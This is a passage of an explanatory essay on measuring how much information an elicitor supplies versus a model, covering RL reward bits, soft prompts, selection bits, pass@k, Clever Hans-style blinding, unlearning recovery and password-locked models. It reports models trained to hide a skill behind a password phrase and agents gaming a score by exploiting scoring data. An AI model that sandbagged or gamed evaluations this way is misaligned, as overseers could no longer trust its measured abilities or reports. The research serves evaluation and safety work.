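A pass-or-fail reward carries 0.80 bits at a success rate of 76%, 0.44 bits at 91%, 0.011 bits at one in a thousand, and none if the model never succeeds. At success rates between 76% and 91%, the 90,000 rewards would contain roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits, and less if the model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others.

The training method can discard even more information. Morris and colleagues used GRPO, which compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for the same problem. If all four attempts succeed, none is better than average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

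Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a more formal argument. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, known as policy gradient, each update to the weights is a direction multiplied by a number called the advantage. The direction would make the attempt more likely, and the learner can calculate it without knowing the reward. The advantage is positive for a better attempt than usual and negative for a worse one. Anything the update reveals about what the grader wants must therefore come through the advantage. By the data processing inequality, a calculation can't add information about something that is absent from its inputs, so

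I(update; reward rule) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B,

where B is the number of values the advantage can take. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the attempt.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, used the argument to predict how small an adapter could be. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has 3 million parameters, which should have been more than enough to hold that information, and it did match full fine-tuning. The company applied the same estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The rewards for its 5.3 million training attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

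Thinking Machines acknowledges that this argument has limits. Other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict what it will observe, might extract much more information from an attempt. As with EDL, the count also leaves out whatever the elicitor conveys by choosing and wording the problems.

A worked solution contains far more information than a reward. A language model typically needs about one bit per token to encode training text, so a solution of a hundred tokens contains about a hundred bits. The personal blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this difference in 60 small training runs, in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. One example should be enough when the label is the number itself, but a model given only a reward needs many attempts.

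If N is 1,024, the label supplies 10 bits. A learner who hears only "right" or "wrong" gains about 0.011 bits from the first guess and needs 512 guesses on average. The post describes the feedback as "too high/too low", which would be much more useful than "right" or "wrong" because each guess could halve the remaining range, so ten guesses would be enough. Both kinds of feedback have two possible values, but they differ in how evenly each guess divides the remaining possibilities.

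### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Training 13 numbers achieved more with rewards than with worked solutions, even though worked solutions contain much more information. Morris and colleagues propose that most of that information records details irrelevant to solving the problem, such as whether the author wrote "gave away" or "handed out". Supervised training trains the model to predict every word, so an adapter with 13 numbers may use its limited capacity to imitate the author's style.

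Rewards don't have this problem, because wording that makes no difference to the answer is no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. Over many attempts, its effects cancel out while those of useful changes accumulate. The July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which describes itself as speculative, gives the same explanation. It concludes that reinforcement learning works quickly when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but can't realistically teach a language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits and the model would almost never earn a reward to begin with.

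Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights have a capacity of about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of capacity per token. The 5.3 million bits of reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would fill less than a millionth of GPT-4's total capacity.

However, the comparison between 91% and 83% doesn't isolate the effect of the number of irrelevant bits, because the model imitated other people's solutions in supervised training but learned from its own attempts in reinforcement learning. Imitating short human solutions could make a model worse by discouraging it from writing out its working. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

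Zhu and colleagues' small adapter also learned from the model's own attempts, but with feedback on every token from the larger adapter's predictions, which carries much more information than a single reward. Its rewards were about 10% higher than those of a small adapter trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. So a small adapter can benefit from a great deal of feedback, and supervised training doesn't always need a large adapter. The explanation about irrelevant bits may still be right, since a teacher that started as the same model probably writes much like its student.

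### Trained prompts as a measure of distance

An elicitor can also train the prompt instead of the weights. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt consists of vectors that don't have to correspond to any token. Training adjusts their numbers, as it would adjust weights, until the model behaves as desired.

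Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by counting trained soft-prompt vectors. The conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that brings the model's loss on a task down to a chosen target. The behaviour is readily accessible to the model if one vector is enough, and remote if it takes hundreds. When there is no natural target, Nordby looks for the point after which another vector makes no meaningful difference.

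In one test, Nordby required small Pythia models to repeat a fixed string of one, five or nine tokens forever. The table gives the loss per token, in nats, for the smallest and largest models.

| Trained vectors | 70M weights, one-token string | 410M weights, one-token string | 70M weights, nine-token string | 410M weights, nine-token string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
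| 1 | 1.81 | 0.158 | 6.42 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 2.37 | 1.82 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.557 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0023 |

With one vector, the larger model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 85% when repeating a single token, and the smaller model about 16%. Four vectors were enough for both models. The nine-token string required many more, but 64 were enough even for the smallest model.

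With 16 vectors, the larger model's loss was 1.40 on the five-token string and 0.557 on the nine-token one, although the shorter string should have been easier. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and expects better settings to fix it.

Chess was at the other extreme. The smallest model improved up to about 512 vectors, and the next size up was still improving slightly at 1,024. Even then, the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models have no real ability to play chess, and that the prompt was using fragments of ability that could improve superficial features such as notation.

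The number of vectors is a poor measure of information, though. Each vector has 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 1,024 in the 410M model, so at 16 bits per number it can hold up to 8,192 or 16,384 bits. Even at 2 bits per number, the storage rate that Thinking Machines cites for trained weights, it could hold about 1,000 or 2,000. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so at 16 bits per number, one trained vector can hold as much information as a written prompt of several hundred tokens.

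This complicates the comparison between models. The larger Pythia model did better with one vector, but its vector also had twice the capacity. The comparison between tasks is even less direct, because Nordby used a different kind of soft prompt for chess, in which a separate small network generated each vector from the players' ratings. For the smallest model, each network has about 66,000 trained numbers, so 512 of them have 34 million, almost half as many as the model itself.

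The capacity of a vector doesn't explain the repetition results either. Specifying nine tokens takes only about 140 bits, far less than one vector can hold, yet one vector was not enough for any of the models. The difficulty must lie in getting the model to recover nine tokens from a single vector, or in finding the right vector by training. Conditional distance therefore measures how easily a behaviour can be reached through the model's input, not how much information the elicitor supplied.

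To count the bits in a trained prompt, one would have to round the numbers in its vectors as coarsely as the behaviour allows and add up the bits that remain. Without that step, a "one-token" prompt can seem to provide much less help than it does. For Qwen2.5-7B, one trained vector has 3,584 numbers at 16 bits each, a capacity of 57,344 bits. That is about 276 times the capacity of the 13 numbers in TinyLoRA.

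## Information supplied by choosing among attempts

An elicitor can also help without writing a prompt or changing weights, by choosing among the model's attempts. If a model makes a thousand attempts at a problem and a mathematician passes on the one that works, the reader gets a solution the model alone would seldom have provided. The information supplied by choosing among attempts, prompts or settings is called selection bits.

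### The cost of a rare success

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it tries, and writes one particular successful attempt, y, with probability P(y). If somebody throws away the failures, the probability that the surviving attempt is y rises to P(y)/p. Every successful attempt becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/p, so its surprisal falls by

log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p bits.

Choosing a successful attempt supplies 1 bit of information if half of the attempts succeed and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does. In the second case, if the chosen attempt had a surprisal of 200 bits, the other 190 bits came from the model's random choices of wording.

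Counting the information in the rewards gives nearly the same answer. A success takes 1,024 verdicts on average, and each supplies about 0.011 bits, for a total of 11.4 bits. The extra 1.4 bits record how many failures came before the success, which isn't needed.

When a task has several steps, the bits the elicitor supplies at each step add up. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right one time in eight, given that it got the earlier ones right. Choosing a correct attempt supplies 3 bits at each step and 15 bits over the whole task, because the model completes the task once in 8⁵ = 32,768 attempts. An elicitor who judges only finished attempts would have to check 32,768 of them on average, while one who picks out a correct step before letting the model continue would need only about 40 tries, eight for each step. Both supply 15 bits, but the second elicitor has to recognise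 a correct step before seeing the steps that follow.

The success rate for each step has to be conditional on the earlier steps being correct. Suppose a model picks the right plan one time in eight and then gets all five steps right. Each step taken alone has a success rate of one in eight, but choosing a correct chain supplies only 3 bits, because once the first step is right, the others are too.

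Random typing is the limiting case. A machine that strikes 27 keys at random, 26 letters and a space, will eventually type the 18 characters of "to be or not to be". Picking out the phrase supplies 18 × log₂ 27, or about 86 bits. Spelling it out for someone who considers all 27 keys equally likely takes the same number of bits, so the person who finds the phrase has in effect written it, and the machine deserves no credit for it.

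If a machine draws tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, picking out a particular 100-token solution from its outputs would take about 1,560 bits, or fewer if many different wordings would be correct. If a language model writes a correct solution once in 1,024 attempts, picking it out takes only 10 bits.

### An expert who chooses an agent's actions

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used selection bits to measure how close AI agents were to completing tasks they almost always failed. An agent here is a language model that software prompts repeatedly so that it can run commands and use tools. If an agent succeeds once in a million runs, repeating the whole task until it succeeds is impractical.

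Phuong and colleagues' first remedy was the milestone method. They divided a task into milestones to be passed in a fixed order, started the agent from a prepared state just before each one, and multiplied the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the chance of completing the whole task in one run was below 1 in 2,700.

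That means selection would have to supply at least 11.4 bits. A successful program or update gives only an upper bound on the information needed, but repeated failure gives a statistical lower bound. This lower bound applies only to selecting from that agent's attempts with that prompt and software. A better prompt might bring success with far less help.

When an agent could not get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues brought in an expert. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the procedure. At each step, the model writes N possible actions, and the researchers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and takes the first action that seems likely to make progress. Taking number i on the list counts as

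log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

Choosing the first action therefore counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6, the third as 3.6 and the sixteenth as 8.1. The formula comes from treating 1/(i(i + 1)) as the probability of choosing number i. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list and fall slowly enough that a choice far down the list doesn't add an absurd number of bits. Phuong and colleagues estimated the agent's probability of succeeding alone as 2 to the power of minus the total bits. If the expert takes the first action, then the third, then the second, the total is 7.2 bits and the estimate is 1 in 144.

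### How well the estimates worked

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure directly. Newer models have overtaken these two, so the success rates are now useful only for checking the methods. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. For the expert method, they made three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step. The table shows four of the tasks, with the percentages also converted to bits.

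| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Estimate from expert's choices | Bits implied by measured rate | Bits implied by expert's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 0.06 | 8.0 |
| Calculating amounts of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 0.14 | 9.0 |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 0.34 | 8.0 |
| Editing and rerunning a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.1 | 7.0 |

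When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten measured success rates fell within the milestone method's margin of error. When they counted any run with the right final answer, seven of the ten fell outside it, and the method generally underestimated success. Agents had reached the answer by routes that the milestones didn't cover, and most real tasks have more such routes.

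Success rates estimated from the expert's choices were much less accurate. They were too low on all ten tasks, and the choices implied about as much help on tasks the agent nearly always completed as on one it nearly always failed. This is because taking the first action counts as 1 bit even if all 16 would have done equally well. The doubling task had eight milestones, and taking the first action eight times counts as 8 bits, which implies the 0.4% success rate in the table.

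Højmark and colleagues conclude that no conversion from these bits to success rates can work. Adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task increases the total by at least 1 bit but barely changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same total as a hard one.

The derivation of selection bits suggests instead counting each step as −log₂ of the share of proposed actions that would make progress. If all 16 actions would make progress, the expert's choice supplies no information; if 12 would, it supplies 0.4 bits; if only one would, it supplies 4 bits. This count requires the expert to judge all 16 actions, which is slow. It still overstates the help if the agent could have recovered from some of the rejected actions.

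Phuong and colleagues' formula is still a valid code length for the message "take number i", and it can give a lower figure than the corrected count. If only one of 16 actions is useful and the model ranked it highest, the formula gives 1 bit, while the corrected count, based on the share of useful actions, gives 4. The lower figure is defensible because the model made part of the choice by ranking the actions.

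### Keeping the progress already made

An expert who approves each step before the agent goes on also protects it from losing good work, and the environment can do the same. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the 40 failures on "Implement paper" to estimate how many further attempts at milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. With 97.5% confidence, they could rule out a higher chance for up to 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent kept every milestone it had passed.

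When success at each of k milestones has a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bpᵏ if each failure erases all progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if progress is kept. An agent whose environment saves its progress therefore gets much of the benefit of step-by-step selection without an expert. So the fact that a task requires many bits of selection is weak evidence that an agent that can save its work and try again will fail. The calculation also assumes that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states an agent reaches by itself, and the failures can't confirm this assumption.

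### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Selection bits also help clarify a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Models trained this way solve many more problems on the first try than the models they started from. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training gave them anything new.

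The pass@k score counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers make many more than k attempts and calculate how often a random k of them would include a success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this method.

The models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) were ahead when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every set of problems. On the Minerva set, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Picking a success out of 128 attempts supplies at most 7 bits. In these terms, Yue and colleagues found that a few bits of selection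 per problem were enough to get nearly everything the trained model could do from the original one. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

A lucky guess also counts as a success, and this matters more as k grows. The answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Picking out the correct guess would supply 10 bits, the same as stating the answer.

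Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's working. Of 25 school word problems that the original model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, five of six problems did, but that is a small sample. They found the same crossover in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing is almost useless. So the original models could produce most of these solutions, though rarely.

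Training changes who has to select among attempts, and how often. If it raises the success rate on a type of problem from one in 128 to one in two, the information needed to pick out a success falls from 7 bits to 1 bit per problem. Over a thousand new problems, that is a reduction of 6,000 bits. An update as small as Morris and colleagues' 208-bit adapter couldn't store a thousand separate choices, so if it produced a reduction that large, it would have to do so through something the problems share.

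### What falling and rising scores can show

A model may have gained something from training even if its pass@k falls at large k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that solves a problem one time in eight is virtually certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike and so reduce its chances on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training data, first-try accuracy on two hard sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

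During the same training, the model began solving some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the original had solved. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the original model's score on difficult tests.

256 failures show only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%, in which case selecting a correct attempt supplies more than 6.4 bits. A problem that needed 9 bits from selection before training may need 5 afterwards, without crossing any sharp threshold. Pass@256 mostly records whether a problem needs less than about 8 bits, so it misses a fall from 3 bits to none. Reporting the bits needed for each problem before and after training would be more informative. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends publishing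 the original model's success rate on each problem, together with the problems it could solve and the trained model can't.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR does create abilities, by making single steps more reliable. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes the chain with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% raises the chain to 17%. The information needed to pick out a success falls from 8.7 bits to 2.6, and each step accounts for about 1.2 bits of that reduction.

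To test this, the researchers invented four systems of symbols with their own rules. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Before this training, the models had failed some chains in all 128 attempts. Afterward, 22.6% of those chains reached a success rate of at least one in eight, and the chains that did averaged 60%.

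The result is good evidence that practice on steps can carry over to longer problems that the model was not rewarded for solving. Whether it shows a new ability depends on how many attempts a model must fail before it counts as lacking one. Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and they use 128 attempts. But a chain with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, the same model would usually count as having had the ability all along.

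The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some of the single operations they had already mastered. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training mainly redistributes probability among a model's possible outputs. It reports that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the final output probabilities, while the models' internal representations of arithmetic errors did not change.

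### Accessible support

Stating the budget in the definition avoids some of this confusion. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so asking what it could conceivably write is uninformative. Training counts as elicitation, or unlocking, if it makes behaviours within the accessible support more frequent, and as capability creation if it extends that support.

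Li and Liu describe common behaviours as lying in basins and rare ones as lying in tails, where repeated sampling can still find them. Other behaviours lie behind barriers, because the model would have to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. The earlier chain of five steps shows how a barrier depends on the help available. Someone who can make only a thousand finished attempts will probably not get the full 15-bit chain, but someone who can check each step needs only 40 tries.

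They also show how far ordinary reinforcement learning can reach when a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. If the reward for an attempt y is R(y) and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained distribution is proportional to

P(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). Raising the success rate from one in 1,024 to one in two multiplies the odds by 1,023, which is 10 bits and requires a β of about 0.14. With a β of 0.5, training can supply only 2.9 bits, which raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. A strong penalty therefore limits how much selection training can replace.

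Accessible support is a useful way to state a claim, but it has no fixed boundary. Li and Liu say that it depends on the model, sampling method, evaluation signal and computing budget. For the crediting rule, the number of bits supplied by selection is more useful than the label. Ten bits leave most of the credit with a model that wrote a long, sound proof, but almost none with a model that only had to produce a number between 0 and 999.

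### Who supplies the checker?

Choosing a successful attempt requires a way to recognise it. For the AIME problems, this was an answer key, which contains about 10 bits per problem. An elicitor who uses the key to select an attempt is supplying information that a user facing a new problem would not have.

For other tasks the user can do the checking. A combination lock with a thousand settings opens only on the right one. If a model suggests settings at random, picking out the right one takes about 10 bits, but the user can get them by trying each suggestion on the lock. Users can select correct programs with software tests, and correct mathematical proofs with proof checkers, in the same way. An elicitor can hand over the checker once, and the user can then select successes on any number of problems. The elicitor's contribution is the length of the checker, if the user doesn't already have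 it, plus the instruction to keep trying. It doesn't include the selection bits for each problem, though the user has to run the attempts.

When testers ask how much a model would help someone, the answer depends partly on how easily that person can check its attempts. A person trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may still be a concern. A doctor given a thousand possible diagnoses of a rare disease is hardly better off, unless there is a quick test for each.

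An expert is the hardest kind of checker to account for, because there may be nobody else with the same judgement. By approving some steps and rejecting others, an expert can lead an agent to an answer without stating it, much as people unwittingly signalled to the horse Clever Hans when to stop tapping.

Developers increasingly let models judge attempts, which reduces outside help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that as the reward becomes less independent of the model, the measured gains depend more on the original model and on regularities in the evaluator that training can exploit. If a model selects among its own attempts and an independent check confirms that it chose well, the selection counts as information supplied by the model. Without that check, the model may have chosen the most persuasive attempts rather than the best ones.

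### Choosing prompts and settings

Experimenters also get good results by choosing among their own attempts. Suppose a team claims that a model learned a task from 16 labelled examples, but the team tried 64 prompts on another 1,000 labelled examples and kept the best one. Perez, Kiela and Cho objected to this practice in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). When they chose prompts using only the few examples the model was supposed to learn from, those prompts did little better than ones picked at random.

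Choosing the best of n prompts supplies at most log₂ n bits, so choosing among 64 prompts supplies at most 6. If the team also tried 16 settings with each prompt, there were 1,024 combinations and the limit is 10 bits. Those bits can raise the score a lot because they apply to every question. They are also easy to pass on, since anyone with the list of prompts needs only the number of the winner. But the team used 1,000 labels to find the winner, and these were left out of the claim about 16 examples.

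The log₂ n bits cover only the choice among attempts. The content of the prompts also counts, unless the model wrote them unaided or the user already had them. If the count already includes the full length of the winning prompt, as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs, adding log₂ n would count the choice twice.

The limit also assumes that the team fixed its list of prompts before seeing any scores. Most people also use the scores to write better prompts. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found a way to limit the information in such a search. They let an agent, run by a Claude Opus model, try to improve other machine-learning models, and told it only whether each new version beat the best so far. It could submit up to 50 versions and had to stop after seven improvements. The first version always counts as an improvement, so there are about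 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 versions. The agent therefore received at most 23.7 bits by its seventh improvement. It did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

In another experiment, the agent saw the scores, and a second model compressed its best strategy into a few words of technical shorthand. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from that note and the training data. Across eight datasets, notes of 32 tokens were mostly enough. For one small language model, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight. At 15.6 bits per token, a 16-token note holds at most 250 bits. The fresh agent could use such a short note because it already knew terms such as "Muon", the name of an optimizer.

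Bertran and colleagues also deliberately produced false progress by giving agents access to the data used for scoring and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 saved versions, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short note. Like Zhu and colleagues' small update, a short note has little room for memorised answers.

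Other searches seem to behave similarly. *Strategist* (2026) describes a search that proposed five reasoning strategies in each of ten rounds. Averaged over 30 benchmarks, accuracy on the training problems stayed 1.2 to 2.5 points above accuracy on hidden ones, and the gap did not widen as the search went on.

But even a few bits can inflate a result if they describe something specific to the test data. Bertran and colleagues' guarantee applies only to new data of the same kind. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied models that rewrote programs to make them run faster. On one task, the test data were evenly spread, and two models found versions that ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the original. When the researchers changed the data so that a few values were very common, the same versions ran only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast. Neither program contained stored answers or a hidden check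 for the test. Each used a method suited to evenly spread data. It takes very few bits to state that the data are evenly spread, yet relying on this fact accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

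## Experiments that keep the answer out of the elicitation data

One way to separate the elicitor's contribution from the model's is to count the bits the elicitor supplies. Another is to have the elicitor supply no information about the tested answers and see whether the model still succeeds. If it does, the answers must have come from the model, and there is no need to measure the elicitor's help. Psychologists used this design long before language models existed.

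### Helpers who don't know the answer

In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts watched in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged tests in which the questioner did not know the answer. In one test, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when nobody present did. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst concluded that people leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and raised their heads slightly at the right count, which stopped it.

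If the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16, the timing of the questioner's small movement supplies all 4 bits needed to identify it. Hans contributed a remarkable ability to notice changes in posture.

Facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak, often a person with autism, while that person types, failed a similar test. In 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested 12 people with autism by showing each person and their facilitator a picture that the other could not see. When the two pictures differed, none of the 12 typed the name of their own picture, and some typed the name of the facilitator's. The facilitators had evidently been writing the messages without realising it.

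Showing the facilitator a different picture is more informative than showing no picture. If the typing had merely stopped, a defender could have said that an uncertain facilitator gives poor support. A typed answer that names the facilitator's picture shows that the words came from the facilitator. Dupre's test of altering the input's structure relies on the same idea.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compared language models to Clever Hans. He argues that someone who knows the right plan may steer a model to it through repeated prompting, then credit the model with planning. He prefers to have a program check the plans. His warning applies to any test in which the prompter knows the solution. One remedy is to use a prompter who doesn't know the solution or who believes a wrong one.

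### Training on some facts and testing on others

Blinding works for a prompter, but fine-tuning requires right answers. The experimenter can still make sure that they are answers to other questions.

Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to study unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. Fine-tuning on the tested facts would not distinguish the two, because a model that had lost them could learn them again.

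Their definition of removal is strict. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

To check whether information remained in a model after unlearning, Deeb and Roger divided a set of facts into five parts and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on the right answers to four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). One set of facts covered the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't tell anyone that Pac-Man came out in 1980, so the training set could not supply the tested answers. Fine-tuning could only reverse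 something the unlearning had done to all the facts alike, such as creating a general tendency to get this kind of question wrong.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. Besides the years, the experiments used facts from general examinations and from a collection of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's score on the fifth part by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, which cancels any gain from practice with multiple-choice questions. For knowledge from pretraining, the ratio was at least 88% with every method when unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge.

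This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model that retained none of the facts would still have a ratio of 42%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is roughly four-fifths of the original margin above guessing.

The same scores give a minimum for the model's contribution in bits. If the four options are equally likely beforehand and the model chooses correctly with probability a, its choice contains at least

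2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

bits about the right answer, where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. At 53%, that is about 0.26 bits per question, or 40 bits for 157 questions. Deeb and Roger did supply a little information about the tested answers, because they picked the best of six learning rates and six stopping points by the score on those questions. A choice among 36 combinations supplies at most 5.2 bits, so in this example at least 35 bits came from the model.

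### How separate the facts have to be

All of this depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked that most directly with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years, trained it on four of the five parts of the data, and tested it on the fifth. The best score was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it was the highest of several runs, and the margin of error was up to 5.5 points.

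An early version of the birthday data mistakenly included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. With that version, fine-tuning recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, and the recovery mostly disappeared for two of the three methods, with ratios below 35%. They don't explain how the duplicates helped, and the explanation isn't obvious, since one person's birthday can't be inferred from a namesake's.

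Real questions overlap more than invented ones. The hazardous-knowledge collection contained near-copies, including two wordings of a question about the same program in a 2014 Jeep. It also contained exercises that tested the same skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger removed both kinds aggressively, leaving only 785 of 3,260 questions, and they say most of the discarded questions were probably harmless.

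The low ratios for birthdays also leave open whether those facts were gone or only better hidden. Deeb and Roger built a model for which they knew the answer. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. They also trained it to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it could not simply suppress the whole subject. Its score on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of them brought the score on the others back to 83%.

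By the formula above, 83% corresponds to at least 1.07 bits per question. A score this high shows that the information is in the weights, so the test can find facts that a model suppresses person by person. But Deeb and Roger point out that it would probably miss facts that were each hidden in a different part of the network, because restoring some would not restore the rest. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

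### Models with a locked skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models with hidden skills instead of hidden facts. They use a qualitative form of the crediting rule, saying that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without effectively providing the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

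To lock a programming skill, the researchers took a capable model with 7 billion weights and a weak one with 1 billion. They trained the capable model to keep giving good answers when the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after the problem, and to imitate the weak model's poor answers when this password was missing or replaced by another sentence. An examiner without the password would see only the poor answers, but the researchers could use it to measure exactly how much skill was left to find.

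They then tried to restore the skill without the password, by fine-tuning on good solutions to other problems. For programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice general-knowledge questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

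One solution to one programming problem could hardly have taught the model to program. The weak model is a rough comparison. The researchers had trained it on good answers to a tenth of the problems, about 380 for programming, and it was still weak. But it is a smaller model, so it may learn less from each example.

The strongest evidence comes from skills that the demonstrations did not cover. The researchers locked one model in both programming and mathematics, then gave it demonstrations from only one of the two. Performance in the other usually recovered about as well as it did with demonstrations from both. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although the results for general knowledge varied from subject to subject. A solution in algebra contains almost nothing about writing C++, so the model must already have been able to write it.

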